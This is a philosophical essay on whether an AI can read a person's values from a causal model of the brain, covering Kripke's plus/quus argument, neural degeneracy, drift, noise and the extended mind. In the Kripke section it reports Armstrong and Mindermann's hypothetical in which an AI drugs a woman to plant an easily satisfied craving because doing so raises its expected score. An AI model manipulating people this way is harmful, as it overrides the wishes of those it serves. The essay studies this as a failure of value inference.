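Several of these findings were correct, and the clock signal is a real part of how the chip works. But none of the methods produced the description that engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and adds or moves numbers accordingly. Jonas and Kording concluded that even unlimited data would not be enough for understanding.

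The study has limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. The chip was only starting the games, with nobody playing them, the methods were basic, and a brain differs from a processor in many ways. According to the paper, a correct hypothesis about the chip's structure would also be fairly easy to test. Someone with unlimited computation could test every hypothesis up to some length, so the study raises a more serious problem for laboratories than for Ku's definition.

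The microprocessor example shows how a search for goals could go wrong at a fine level of detail. The same transistors run all three games, and the games differ in the programs stored in memory. Someone who studied only the wiring would never learn that one game involves climbing past barrels. If a brain's preferences similarly depend on how its connections are currently set, a correct account of its cell types and regions could leave those preferences out.

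### Better for whom?

The commenter Charlie Steiner asked Ku who gets a better explanation from beliefs and wants, since Laplace's demon could predict a person's choices without them. The demon could also predict the microscopic state of the person's brain, which no model based on wants could do. Steiner had already suggested that Ku look for preferences in our model of a person instead of in the person, and treat them as parts of a story we tell from the intentional stance.

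Ku had already replied, as a functionalist, that states playing the right role really are beliefs or desires. In a separate discussion of consciousness, she wrote that a reductionist posits nothing extra but allows synonyms for combinations of the same physical stuff. On this view, it doesn't matter that the demon never uses the word "wants". Hoel's thermostat example supports her. In principle, we could predict the thermostat's reading from every particle in the room, but many other arrangements of particles would have produced the same reading. The temperature is a better account of what caused the reading, and the room has a temperature whether or not the demon mentions it.

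This is a good reply to someone who denies that wants exist, but Steiner didn't deny that. He asked what makes one explanation better than another. The man fits the role "takes any biscuit he sees" with some errors, and the role "likes biscuits and cares about his nephew" with fewer. Functionalism implies that the states filling either role are real, but it doesn't settle which role an AI should use when it decides what to do for him.

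Ku could answer that "better" means better by her published criteria, so everyone who applied them would choose the same grain. But Dennett's and Hoel's standards can lead to different grains, and Steiner wanted the demon to use his own standard. We would still need a reason to serve the wants found by using one particular standard.

Ku doesn't answer this last point in her comments, but she has suggested something that might help. She hopes that one could program a theory that corrects itself and eventually becomes the right one, as long as it starts out adequate. An AI using this approach could read the man's brain at a provisional grain, work out his own standards for what counts as wanting something, and then read his brain again at the grain those standards favour. This would go some way towards what Steiner asked for. But nobody has shown that different starting points would lead to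 the same result, and if the first reading merged his wish to eat the biscuit with his wish to save it, it might contain nothing that would prompt a second look.

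## Neural noise and different circuits with the same function

So far, the forager's cell b has copied the sensor perfectly, and we have interpreted only one forager. Real nerve cells are less reliable, and no two brains have the same wiring.

If b copies the sensor only 95 times in 100, Chalmers's strong conditional fails on a strict reading, because a 1 in the sensor no longer guarantees a 1 in b. We can repair the conditional by putting probabilities in the machine table, so that when the sensor is 1, b becomes 1 with probability 0.95.

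Suppose a second forager, unlike the first, walks to its food when the voltage in cell d is low. If we use the first animal's mapping, the second animal breaks the XNOR rule at every step. We can fix this by flipping the label on d, which gives the second animal the natural reading, or equally well by flipping the label on b, which gives it the reversed one. So even if we had settled on the natural reading of the first animal, we would have to choose again for the second.

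Three terms help to keep these problems apart:

- *Noise* is variation in one system's states or behaviour while its situation stays the same, as when b sometimes miscopies the sensor.
- *Degeneracy* is the biologists' name for different structures that perform the same function, such as the two foragers' circuits.
- *Multiple realizability* is the philosophers' claim that one kind of mental state, such as a pain or a wish, can occur in different kinds of physical thing.

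### Twenty million lobster circuits

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied degeneracy in a small group of nerve cells that drives the pyloric rhythm, a repeating three-phase movement pattern in the stomach of lobsters and other crustaceans. Their computer model had three cells and seven connections. They simulated every combination of five or six versions of each cell and five or six strengths for each connection, ranging from 0 to 100 nanosiemens (a unit of electrical conductance).

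| Requirement | Circuits that met it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| none | 20,250,000 | 100% |
| the cells fire in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| 15 features of the rhythm also fall within the range measured in 99 lobsters | 452,516 | 2.2% |

All 150 combinations of cells appeared among the 452,516 circuits. Six of the seven connections took every strength from 0 to 100 nanosiemens, while the seventh was above 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the circuits. Prinz and colleagues picked one circuit with a medium-speed rhythm and found 633 that matched it to within 10% on all 15 features. Among those 633, most of the connections still varied over the whole range. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* reports a similar spread in another set of model circuits, where seven of 15 parameters covered more than 94% of their allowed range.

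These models are simplified, and real lobsters may use less of the range, although measured conductances of the same cell do differ severalfold between animals. Nearly 98% of the circuits failed, so the combination of strengths matters a great deal.

If preferences are anything like this rhythm, we can't map a preference to the strength of a particular connection. A connection could be strong in one person's brain and missing from another's, and the two people could still have the same preference.

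Circuits that behave alike in ordinary conditions may behave differently in unusual ones. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* describes such differences, which researchers can reveal by injecting current and watching how the rhythm shifts. Ku considers a brain's responses to all possible inputs, so two people who made the same choices all their lives might count as running different algorithms because they would respond differently to a drug that neither would ever take.

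Degeneracy also limits what we can learn from a wiring diagram. In 2025 Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar trained simulated networks to imitate others that had the same connection strengths but different cell properties. The shared wiring often left the activity largely undetermined, but recordings from a small subset of cells could remove the ambiguity. Less information may be enough to explain simple behaviour. In the same year Pugliese and colleagues simulated the wiring of a fly's nerve cord and isolated three cells that could produce a walking rhythm. Someone with Ku's complete causal model would also know the cell properties, but an AI working from a scan of a dead brain might not.

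### Codes that drift

Within a single brain, the activity that encodes a familiar task can also change over days and weeks while behaviour stays the same, which is called *representational drift*. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* describes an influential study by Driscoll and colleagues of mice that had already learned to run a T-shaped maze almost perfectly. Cells in the posterior parietal cortex gradually changed the places in the maze to which they responded most. The researchers trained a decoder, a program that works out the animal's situation from its brain activity, on one day's recordings, and it did progressively worse on later days. Carl Schoonover and colleagues found a larger change in the smell cortex of mice, where a decoder trained on the first day performed close to chance after 32 days.

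Drift is not universal. *A persistent prefrontal reference frame across time and task rules* cites evidence of cells with stable responses in sensory cortex and in part of the hippocampus. Some drift may also arise simply because animals sample the same scene differently on different days.

One explanation for stable behaviour is that activity drifts in ways that don't affect later cells. If a later cell responds to the sum of two others, one can fall while the other rises by the same amount, and the later cell's response won't change. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* calls these directions of drift a "null coding space". But the decoders' failure suggests that some drift lies outside this space, unless the decoders relied on directions that the brain doesn't use. If some drift does lie outside it, later cells also have to adjust to keep behaviour stable.

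### What a changing mapping costs

If we map cell activity to wishes, drift forces us to revise the mapping from week to week, and each revision adds bits to the description. Suppose the woman with the umbrella leaves it at home on windy mornings because she doesn't want to break a present from her sister. Suppose also that this wish takes 8 bits to state in her algorithm and 10 bits to locate in her brain, and that including it saves 30 bits of corrections over a year. The shortest description then includes it. If the cells that carry the wish change every week, locating it takes 520 bits over the year, and the shortest description leaves it out. Her wishes are the same in both cases, but an AI that relied on the shortest description would protect her umbrella only in the first.

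Differences between people have the same effect. If every brain needs its own mapping, wishes that rarely affect behaviour will be the first ones the attribution misses.

We could avoid this problem with a single rule that identifies a wish by its causes and effects. For example, the rule might pick out whatever activity rises with the wind and makes her less likely to take the umbrella. Ku's implementation function could contain such a rule because it maps whole brain states, which include the current strength of every connection. If the rule were general and not a long list of cases, it would work every week, and perhaps for every person.

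Geometry might make a general rule easier to write. *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* reports that drift within a region is consistent with orthogonal transformations, which rotate or reflect a pattern of activity without changing the distances between its states. If so, we could recognise a code by those distances even after its cells had changed.

But a reflection can swap wanting with avoiding and leave every distance the same. A rule based only on shape would therefore fit the reversed reading just as well as the natural one. If drift is gradual, we could keep the labels from flipping by following one person's code from day to day. We would still need another way to choose the first labels, and we couldn't carry them over to another person, because no series of small changes connects the two brains.

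### Whether different brains realize the same state

Putnam used multiple realizability to argue against the identity theory, which Hemmo and Shenker defend. He thought it unlikely that a mammal, a reptile and an octopus in pain were all in the same type of brain state. If he was right, one mapping rule might not even cover all known animals.

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected in 1999 that neuroscientists identify the same brain areas in different species, partly by what the areas do. They argued that mental states seem multiply realized because philosophers describe the mind coarsely and the brain finely. A person's pain also differs in detail from an octopus's, so if we describe both mind and brain finely, neither is quite the same in the two species.

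Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro have proposed stricter tests for multiple realization. Two corkscrews that pull the cork by different mechanisms, such as a single lever and a pair of wings, may count as different realizations, but two that differ only in colour don't, because colour has nothing to do with pulling corks. Polger and Shapiro also exclude ordinary variation among members of one kind, and conclude that convincing examples of multiple realization in brains are rarer than philosophers had assumed.

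By these tests, the lobster circuits are probably not a case of multiple realization, because they have the same three cells and differ mainly in the cells' properties and the strength of their connections. Degeneracy is therefore much better established than multiple realizability. This may make extracting human values somewhat easier, since a mapping rule would have to handle large differences in detail but perhaps not different kinds of mechanism.

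### Noise and wrong inference

People also vary from one occasion to the next. Beck, Ma and colleagues argue in *Not Noisy, Just Wrong* (2012) that much of this variation comes from inference that uses the wrong assumptions. They imagine a politician who receives an approval rating from two polling companies every week. One company asks 900 people and the other asks 100, so the best estimate weights their results by 0.9 and 0.1. A politician who wrongly assumes equal samples will take a plain average. If the true rating stays at 60%, the standard deviation of the plain average is about 2.6 points, compared with 1.5 for the best estimate. The politician's estimates look noisier even though the arithmetic adds no randomness.

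The effect can be much larger. In one of Beck and colleagues' simulations, two units estimated the tilt of a striped pattern from an image with slight random speckle. The unit set up for the wrong stripe width varied 54 times as much as the unit set up for the right one. Adding more cells averages out independent noise in single cells, but it doesn't reduce the effect of a wrong assumption that all the cells share.

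Suppose the woman gives equal weight to a good weather forecast and a poor one. If we attribute ideal weights to her, we have to correct our prediction every morning the poor forecast misleads her. If we write equal weights into her algorithm, we add a few bits to its description once. The equal weighting, which looked like noise, is then part of how she decides, whether or not we also call it a mistake.

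Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016), in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, measured how much of the variability in people's choices comes from vision, inference and the final response. Participants saw between 2 and 16 striped patterns, drawn like cards from one of two or three decks, and said which deck it was. The more patterns they saw, the more their choices varied around the ideal ones. Randomness in the final response can't explain this increase, because it would add the same amount after 2 patterns as after 16. Poor eyesight could explain it only if people struggled to notice tilts of about 20 degrees, but a second experiment put their threshold at about 2.4 degrees. In a model that included all three sources, inference accounted for 89% of the variability in the first experiment and 96% in the second.

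Drugowitsch and colleagues then showed people the same sequences twice without telling them. Someone with a fixed bias, such as giving too much weight to recent cards, should make the same choice both times. Such biases explained about a third of the departure from ideal choices, and most of the rest varied between showings. The results support Beck and colleagues on the importance of inference, but a fixed wrong rule explains only the smaller part of the variation in this task.

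The inconsistent part may not be pure chance either. The participants saw the same cards twice, but their brains were in different states each time. Running a complete causal model twice from the same state would show how much variation remained.

### Sampling and changeable preferences

Random variation could also be a step in the algorithm. Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Noise in Cognition*, propose that the brain approximates probabilities by *sampling*. It starts with one hypothesis, makes small random changes to it, and tends to keep those that make it more probable. Over many steps, it spends time on each hypothesis in proportion to its probability.

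The walker example shows how sampling could produce variable choices. Her credence in rain is 0.3, and by exact calculation she should take the umbrella. If she instead imagines three mornings at random and decides by how many are wet, she leaves the umbrella at home when all three are dry, which happens about 34% of the time. Her credence and utilities are the same every morning, so the variation comes entirely from the sampling.

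We could also say that she calculates exactly and then errs 34% of the time. On mornings like this one, encoding each choice takes about 0.93 bits under either account, so compression doesn't favour either. Their predictions differ when her credence changes. If it falls to 0.05, the sampling account predicts that she will still take the umbrella on about 14% of mornings, while a fixed error rate predicts 34%.

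Sanborn and colleagues' best evidence comes from how people's responses vary. When participants tried to tap a key every three seconds, most changes between successive intervals were small but a few were very large, and each interval depended on others long before it. Some sampling methods produce both patterns, whereas independent bell-curve noise produces neither. *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference* (Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert, 2014) compared many models of people's choices and rejected one in which people average a few samples. This counts against my simple version of the walker, but Sanborn and colleagues favour more elaborate sampling methods.

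For values, the more troubling possibility is that the preferences themselves vary. Sanborn and colleagues report that people who choose twice between gambles of similar value reverse their choice about 25% of the time. But when one gamble is plainly better, people are rarely inconsistent, with rates of 2.39% and 5.48% in two studies. For example, one gamble might offer a 15% chance of £30 and a 10% chance of £10, and the other the same prizes with the chances swapped. One explanation is that people use a different utility function each time they choose. Every such function gives the plainly better gamble a higher utility, so people's choices would vary only when the gambles are close in value.

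Suppose the man with the biscuit eats the last one on seven evenings out of ten and saves it for his nephew on the other three. If he has a fixed preference for eating it but acts on that preference noisily, an AI might reasonably offer him the biscuit on all ten evenings. If he weighs his appetite against his nephew again each evening, he already gets what he wants every time, and an AI that offered him the biscuit on all ten would be working against him on three.

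We could test this by offering him a choice between one biscuit for himself and the same biscuit plus one for his nephew. If noise affects his final response regardless of the options, he will sometimes choose the first option. If his preferences vary but he never wants his nephew to go without, he will always choose the second. However, a man with fixed preferences might also choose the second every time, if he notices when one option is better in every respect and noise affects only his closer decisions.

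## Telling a mistake from a rule

If we watch someone choose often enough, random noise averages out, but a regular bias does not. Suppose an umbrella costs £20 by card and £18 in cash, and a woman would have to walk to a cash machine to get the lower price. She pays by card if the shop's sign offers a cash discount, but walks to the machine if it warns of a card surcharge, even though the prices and the walk are the same. She does this in every shop. We can explain her choices in at least three ways.

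| What she wants | Her mistake | What a helpful AI would do |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the walk is worth £1 to her | paying by card when the sign offers a discount | remind her about the cash machine |
| Avoiding the walk is worth £3 to her | walking when the sign warns of a surcharge | tell her to use her card |
| She dislikes paying surcharges as such | none | leave her alone |

An algorithm that ignored the sign would predict the wrong choice in half the shops, so any algorithm that fits her brain well must include a clause about signs. In the first two explanations, the clause is part of the process that turns her wishes into choices, and in the third it is part of the wishes. As with the four mornings when she left her umbrella at home, compression doesn't help us choose between the explanations, and charity favours the one in which she makes no mistake.

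But some regular influences on choice are hard to see as reflecting what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. An algorithm that reproduced this effect would fit those people's brains better than one that didn't, yet few of them would say that the digits made the chocolate more valuable to them.

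### Competence and performance

The distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in the 1960s between competence and performance seems to be what we need. A speaker's *competence* is her knowledge of her language, and her *performance* is how she uses it in real situations, where limited memory, distraction and slips of the tongue interfere. For example, "the umbrella the sister bought broke" is easy to follow, but most people get lost in "the umbrella the sister the woman phoned bought broke". The same rule of grammar produces both sentences, so linguists credit English speakers with the rule and attribute the confusion to limited memory.

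For any system, competence is the rule we attribute to it, and performance is what it does when affected by error, fatigue and limited memory. Someone extracting the woman's values wants her competence as a decision maker, meaning her credences, her utilities and how she combines them. But we could explain away any choice that doesn't fit the rule as a failure of performance, so we need a test of which choices reflect the rule. Saul Kripke's 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* argues that no fact about a person could provide such a test.

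### Plus and quus

Kripke presents the argument as one that struck him while reading Wittgenstein. In the version that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* sets out, a man has never added numbers as large as 57. When we ask him for 68 + 57, he answers 125. A sceptic then claims that he has always used "+" for a different function, *quus*:

- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
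- x quus y = 5, otherwise

If he meant this function, he should answer 5 to go on using the sign as before. The sceptic agrees that 125 is the sum of the two numbers and that the man remembers his past perfectly. She asks what made it true that he meant plus, since all his earlier answers fit both functions. She lets him cite any fact about his mind or behaviour, so he is in much the same position as Ku's observer, who has a complete model of the brain.

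He might say he learned a general method of counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. The sceptic replies that by "count" he may have meant "quount", which differs from counting when the heaps are large. Any further rule he cites to explain "count" can be reinterpreted in the same way.

A better answer is that he was disposed to say 125 before anyone asked. Ku's provision that we look at a brain's responses to all possible inputs would establish this, because we could put the question to the model. This rules out quus as defined above. But Kripke has three objections to reading what someone means from his dispositions:

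- Dispositions are finite. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for numbers too long for the man to add in his lifetime. None of his possible answers distinguishes the two functions.
- People are disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes Smith, who always fails to carry and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. If Smith means whatever function his answers fit, he means addition without carrying, and 28 is correct.
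- A disposition concerns what someone will do, but what he means by "+" settles what he should do. Kripke thought that almost all the other objections came down to this one.

These objections affect Ku's provision. Two numbers with a million digits each are a possible input, and the woman would give up on adding them. An algorithm that adds short numbers and gives up on long ones matches her brain on every input, whereas addition matches it only on the short ones. The same problem arises with choices. If we offered her 10,000 insurance policies, she might take the first on the list, and we would have to decide whether she prefers policies that come first.

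Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a person's complete policy covers situations where an AI has manipulated them, perhaps by injecting a drug that makes them pursue a new goal. At least three interpretations fit the policy. The person may be rational and truly want the new goal when drugged. They may have become irrational, but the drug happens to push them towards what they now want. Or they may still want what they always did, but the drug overrides it.

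Most of us would choose the last interpretation, but an AI could do harm by giving the others even a small probability. Suppose the AI is 99% sure that the woman's ordinary wishes are her real ones, and that her life scores 60 out of 100 if the AI leaves her alone. If it instead gives her a drug that makes her crave a cheap sweet every hour, her life scores 59.8 by her ordinary wishes and 100 if the craving counts as a real wish. The expected score with the drug is 0.99 × 59.8 + 0.01 × 100, or about 60.2, so the AI would drug her. These numbers are invented, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that such an AI can gain this way whenever it can find a wish that is easy enough to satisfy.

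### A calculator that never carries

Kripke extended the argument to machines. A calculator can display only so many digits, its wires can melt, and its parts can jam, so its physical workings alone don't establish that it embodies addition. The same objection applies to the claim that a brain embodies a rule.

Suppose a calculator shows 28 for 19 + 19. A customer who bought it to do her accounts would return it as broken. But a teacher might have built an identical device to show pupils what happens when they forget to carry, and his would be broken if it showed 38. Kripke concluded that we can't tell a breakdown from correct operation by the physical machine alone, only by reference to what its designer intended.

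Chalmers's conditions on implementation don't distinguish mistakes from rules either, because under them a reliable fault is part of the algorithm. The calculator follows the machine table for addition without carrying, and would do so for sums that nobody enters, so it implements that table, not the one for ordinary addition.

Kripke also used this point against functionalism, which Ku holds. Functionalism defines beliefs and desires by their roles, but real brains play those roles imperfectly, so we have to choose a role before we can call a departure from it a fault.

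We can ask a calculator's designer whether an output is a mistake, but a brain has no designer. The woman's teachers intended her to add and could correct her sums, but nobody intended her to want dry walks. Even if an advertiser had deliberately taught her to hate surcharges, we would not decide what she values by asking him.

### Dispositions under ideal conditions

One reply to Kripke is that dispositions cover more cases than he allows. Simon Blackburn points out that a glass would break if someone struck it on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. In the same way, a woman who adds small numbers correctly might have an extended disposition to add enormous ones. Paul Boghossian answers that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without changing, but the woman might need a brain the size of the universe to add such numbers. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's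 version of the objection, she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with such a brain, but this doesn't show that she has the potential to become world champion.

Kripke argued that we can't adequately specify the ideal conditions. If we describe them physically, for instance as extra brain matter and a longer life, we have no idea what the person would answer, and she might go mad. If we add that she would be carrying out her intentions for the "+" sign, we assume what we set out to explain. Ku's unlimited computation weakens the first objection, because we could add simulated neurons and see what happened. But we could add them in many ways, and if some enlarged brains gave sums and others gave nonsense, we would have to decide which were still hers.

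In Jared Warren's version (2020), someone means addition if she is stably disposed to give sums in normal situations, where nothing such as drunkenness, exhaustion or mind-altering chemicals interferes with her thinking. Her disposition is stable if the proportion of wrong answers tends towards zero as she answers more questions.

This would give Ku a useful filter, since we could ignore the woman's responses when she is drugged or exhausted. That would deal with the hourly sweets. But she is clearheaded in the umbrella shop, and her reaction to the surcharge sign is at least as stable as her arithmetic, so the filter doesn't remove her bias, just as it doesn't remove Smith's missing carry. People can also dispute which conditions count as normal for preferences. When the man with the last biscuit is hungry, he is more likely to eat it than to save it for his nephew, and someone has to decide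 whether hunger is interfering with his preference or is part of it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a more general objection. A woman who meant some odd function and kept giving sums by mistake would also pass Warren's test. To exclude her, we seem to need a condition about what she means, and then our description of normal situations is no longer purely physical.

### Simpler rules

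David Lewis argued in 1983 that a person who appears to be adding means addition, not quaddition, a function that matches addition for small numbers but not for large ones. On his account, adding is going on in the same way when the numbers get big, quadding is doing something different, and nothing in the person constitutes an intention to treat some numbers differently. Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others, and that natural ones are better candidates for what someone means. He considered quadding less natural, "worse by a disjunction", because its rule has one case for small numbers and another for large ones. Boghossian doubts that one notion of naturalness can cover both the properties in scientific laws and mathematical functions.

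Ku's preference for compression works in a similar way, and a causal model of the brain strengthens Lewis's argument. A brain that computed quus in its original form would need some part that compared numbers with 57. If we searched the model and found no such part, we would have good reason to reject quus. With million-digit numbers, the woman's brain repeats the same steps for each column until it runs out of memory, without checking the numbers' length and switching methods. We can therefore describe it as adding with a limited workspace, much as a linguist describes someone who gets lost in a nested sentence. This is probably the best defence of the line between competence and performance when limited memory causes the failure.

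A preference for simpler algorithms helps much less with regular errors. If Smith never carries when he adds, the preference makes it more likely that his rule is to add without carrying, since that procedure is simpler than adding with carrying. Only a carrying mechanism in his brain that failed to work would count against this.

The woman's case is harder still. Lewis's standard counts against the explanation that avoiding the walk is worth £3 to her under one sign and £1 under the other, because that explanation contains a disjunction. This suggests she makes a mistake under one of the signs, but we can't use the standard to determine which, because £1 and £3 are equally natural amounts. The explanation that she dislikes surcharges contains no disjunction, and if it is right, she makes no mistake.

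### What natural selection favoured

Evolution might take the designer's place. A heart's function is to pump blood because ancestors whose hearts pumped well were more likely to survive, so a heart that stops has malfunctioned, whatever anyone intended. The philosopher Ruth Millikan applies this idea to thought. On her view, a brain mechanism makes a mistake when it fails to do what its predecessors were selected for doing. It is a further question whether such functions can also determine what a brain state refers to.

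On this view, one of the brain's responses is an error if the mechanism behind it was not doing what natural selection had favoured. This seems right for seizures. But no ancestor gained or lost anything by how they treated million-digit numbers, so selection could not have favoured addition over a function that differs from addition only for such numbers.

The standard is also unsuitable for finding a person's values, because it reflects evolution's goals instead of the person's. Armstrong and Mindermann consider redefining irrational behaviour as the best use of limited thinking in the environment of our ancestors. They expect this could turn many biases into optimal behaviour, but object that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, "which is certainly not the case". If a strong reaction to losses helped people who were close to starvation, the woman's walk to the cash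 machine would count as her brain working properly. By the same standard, her decision not to have children might count as a fault.

### The woman's own corrections

Suppose Smith says that 19 + 19 is 28. If we then give him two heaps of 19 marbles and he counts 38, he will probably say that he forgot to carry. His correction gives us a reason, from Smith himself, to call 28 a mistake. Such judgements are central to Crispin Wright's account of intention, on which a person's best judgement about what she intends determines what she intends. Wright also rejects the appeal to simplicity, because we know what we mean by "+" without working out which hypothesis best explains our past answers.

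Ku's specification depends on something similar, which it applies in two stages. The first matches the brain to a decision algorithm, counting all the brain's responses as evidence. The second looks for the person's rational values by simulating many ways the person could go on and giving more weight to those that better satisfy her own higher-order criteria, meaning her standards for what to value and how to decide. It also tries to exclude distortions, which Ku defines as changes in value that these criteria do not govern. Ku expects distortions to include the effects of noise, biases and mere associations. She had earlier tried to extract the criteria and apply them directly, but decided that the brain was too messy for this.

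For Ku, the sign's effect on the woman is a distortion if it has no basis in her own standards. A commenter on *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* doubted that this was enough, since "One person's bias may be another person's taste." Ku answered that even a higher-order criterion that the person ends up rejecting is more like a reason that other reasons outweigh, not a distortion. This separates bias from taste if we already know the person's criteria.

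But we find the criteria in the first stage, where we had no way to mark responses as mistakes. If Smith counts marbles in groups of ten and loses track of the groups just as he loses the carry, he will approve of 28. More realistically, people's judgements about their own rationality depend on how the question is presented. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study of the Allais paradox, in which many people's choices between gambles violate standard decision theory. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Other research found that question order affects what people say about their values.

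The possible inputs include every argument in every order. Some will lead the woman to dismiss the sign as a trick of wording, and a salesman could provide others that lead her to defend her dislike of surcharges. Ku would weight these outcomes by how well she decided, how much she remained herself, and how likely each was. The first weight relies on her standards for deciding well, which the salesman has been trying to change. Weighting by likelihood would help if few of her probable futures included such a salesman, and her judgements in the rest might largely agree.

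### Accepting the sceptic's conclusion

Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts that the kind of fact the sceptic asked for does not exist, but he thinks we can still say what people mean. We may say that someone means addition if their answers agree with ours often enough and their wrong answers are not bizarre. On this view, Smith's answer of 28 is a mistake because the rest of us answer 38.

An AI that followed this approach would treat a response as an error if other people would. That works fairly well for arithmetic, and perhaps for price signs, since most shoppers would agree on reflection that £2 is £2 however it is worded on the sign. It works badly for tastes, because the only man in town who enjoys walking in the rain is not making a mistake. Communities also explain the same conduct differently, as a 1984 comparison of American and Indian participants found.

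The sceptical view may also undermine itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its defenders say that sentences about meaning do something other than state facts, and so are correct in some circumstances and not in others. But then something has to determine which circumstances those are, and the sceptic has denied that anything could. That denial also covers the sentence telling an AI to serve the woman's values.

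Other philosophers take facts about meaning to be real but not reducible to anything more basic. Boghossian is sympathetic to this view for the contents of thoughts. He argues that, because our dispositions are finite, meanings can't depend only on facts of other kinds if they are determinate. In that case, two women could be physically identical and still mean different things, and even a complete causal model would leave out the difference. Ku's approach requires this to be false.

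### What Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers

Armstrong and Mindermann's result about simplicity doesn't depend on doubts about meaning. It assumes that an observer knows the environment and the person's exact policy, and uses a language in which a few simple operations, such as reversing both the planner and the reward function, never add more than c bits. Any pair of planner and reward function then differs in length from its reversal by at most c bits. Three absurd pairs are also within c bits of the shortest pair that fits the policy. In one the person has no preferences, in another she wants exactly whatever she does, and in the third she always does the worst thing by her own standards. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that similar results hold if we count running time as well as length. The claim that the sensible pair is longer than the absurd ones remains a conjecture,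 and the theorem doesn't rule out that an observer could identify the person's values by making further assumptions or looking inside the brain.

Their own example suggests how looking inside could help. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if he has the two remaining tens. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to lose to flatter Bob, and have judged from his confident play that he has the tens. In this hand, the two goals are opposites but lead to the same action. But a program for the first Alice estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls if they are above one half, while a program for the second estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls if they are below one half.

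With a causal model of her brain, we could change the cards while keeping Bob's behaviour the same and see whether her decision changed. We would also learn which Alice had made a mistake if Bob turned out to have a weak hand. Armstrong and Mindermann add that this works only if we are confident the variables in her program mean what their names suggest. Variables in a brain have no names, so we might find a quantity that depends on her cards and makes her call when it is high, and still not know whether it is her estimate of her chance of winning or of losing.

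## Where the human decision-making system ends

Until now the forager's d has been fixed, or an experimenter has set it by hand. Suppose the animal also has a stomach, which sets d to 1 when it is empty and 0 when it is full. On the natural reading, the forager wants food when it is hungry and avoids it after a meal. Whether the stomach is part of the system that decides is more than a question about words, because inputs and outputs partly define an algorithm, so we get a different algorithm each time we move the boundary.

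| What the boundary encloses | Inputs | Stored states | Rows in the machine table | Wanting food is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the gate that sets the movement | b and d | none | 4 | a signal from outside |
| the gate, b and d | sensor and stomach | b and d | 16 | a state that copies a signal from outside |
| the gate, b, d and the stomach | sensor and swallowed food | b, d and the stomach | 32 | a state that the system brings about itself |

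The animal behaves identically in all three rows. Each row also meets Chalmers's conditions on implementation, since the parts are separate and the transitions reliable. We therefore can't learn which boundary is right from experiments on the animal.

An empty stomach releases the hormone ghrelin, which travels in the blood to the brain and raises appetite. Suppose the man with the last biscuit values eating it at 8 when his ghrelin is high and at 2 when it is low, and always values saving it for his nephew at 5. If the decision-making system is only his brain, ghrelin is an input, and he has one steady preference, to eat the biscuit when ghrelin is high and save it otherwise. If the system also includes his gut, his hunger is part of the system's state, and what he wants changes as his ghrelin rises and falls.

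Whether the gut is part of the decision-making system matters when something interferes with its signal. Drugs such as semaglutide imitate another gut hormone, which the body releases after meals, and people who take them usually want less food. Suppose someone injects the man without telling him, and he pushes the plate away. If the gut is outside the system, the injection has in effect given his brain false information about his last meal without changing his preferences. If the gut is inside, the injection has changed what he wants. An AI that took the first view would remind him that he hasn't eaten since noon, while one that took the second would clear the table. If he had chosen to take the drug in order to eat less, his reasons for taking it would be better evidence of his values than his appetite, wherever we drew the boundary.

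### Otto's notebook

The gut is at least inside the body. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argued that a person's mind can include things outside it. They listed themselves in order of how strongly they believed this, so Chalmers, who set the conditions on implementation, came second. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If part of the world does a job that we would readily call thinking if it happened in the head, it is part of the thinking.
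2. A person can have a belief without having it in mind. Inga believes that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street even before she stops to remember the address.
3. What makes such stored information a belief is the role it plays in guiding action, and something outside the skin can play that role.
4. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. His entry about the museum guides him as Inga's memory guides her.
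5. So Otto believes that the museum is on 53rd Street before he opens the notebook, and part of that belief is on paper.

The evidence for thinking outside the head came partly from the game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio estimated that rotating a shape 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head but only about 300 with a button, including the time to select the button. Players often rotate shapes on the screen to find out whether they will fit, not just to place them.

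Clark and Chalmers also describe a twin who is identical to Otto from the skin inwards but whose notebook gives the museum's address as 51st Street. The twin walks to 51st Street, and the simplest explanation is that he believes the museum is there. We could say instead that each man believes the museum is at whatever address his notebook gives, but then we would have to mention the notebook to explain nearly everything they do. Clark and Chalmers compare this to explaining Inga's walk to the museum in terms of her beliefs about her own memory.

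Clark and Chalmers count a notebook as part of its owner's mind only under certain conditions. Otto consults his whenever it is relevant, can easily find what he needs, and trusts what he reads. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it, although they are unsure whether belief requires this.

### Causes, parts and tools

The most common objection is that Otto's notebook affects his thinking without being part of it. Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, use the term *coupling-constitution fallacy* for inferring that something is part of a cognitive process because it affects that process. Motor neurons make a muscle contract, for example, but they are not part of the muscle. Similarly, carrying a rock everywhere and trusting it completely wouldn't make it part of a person's memory.

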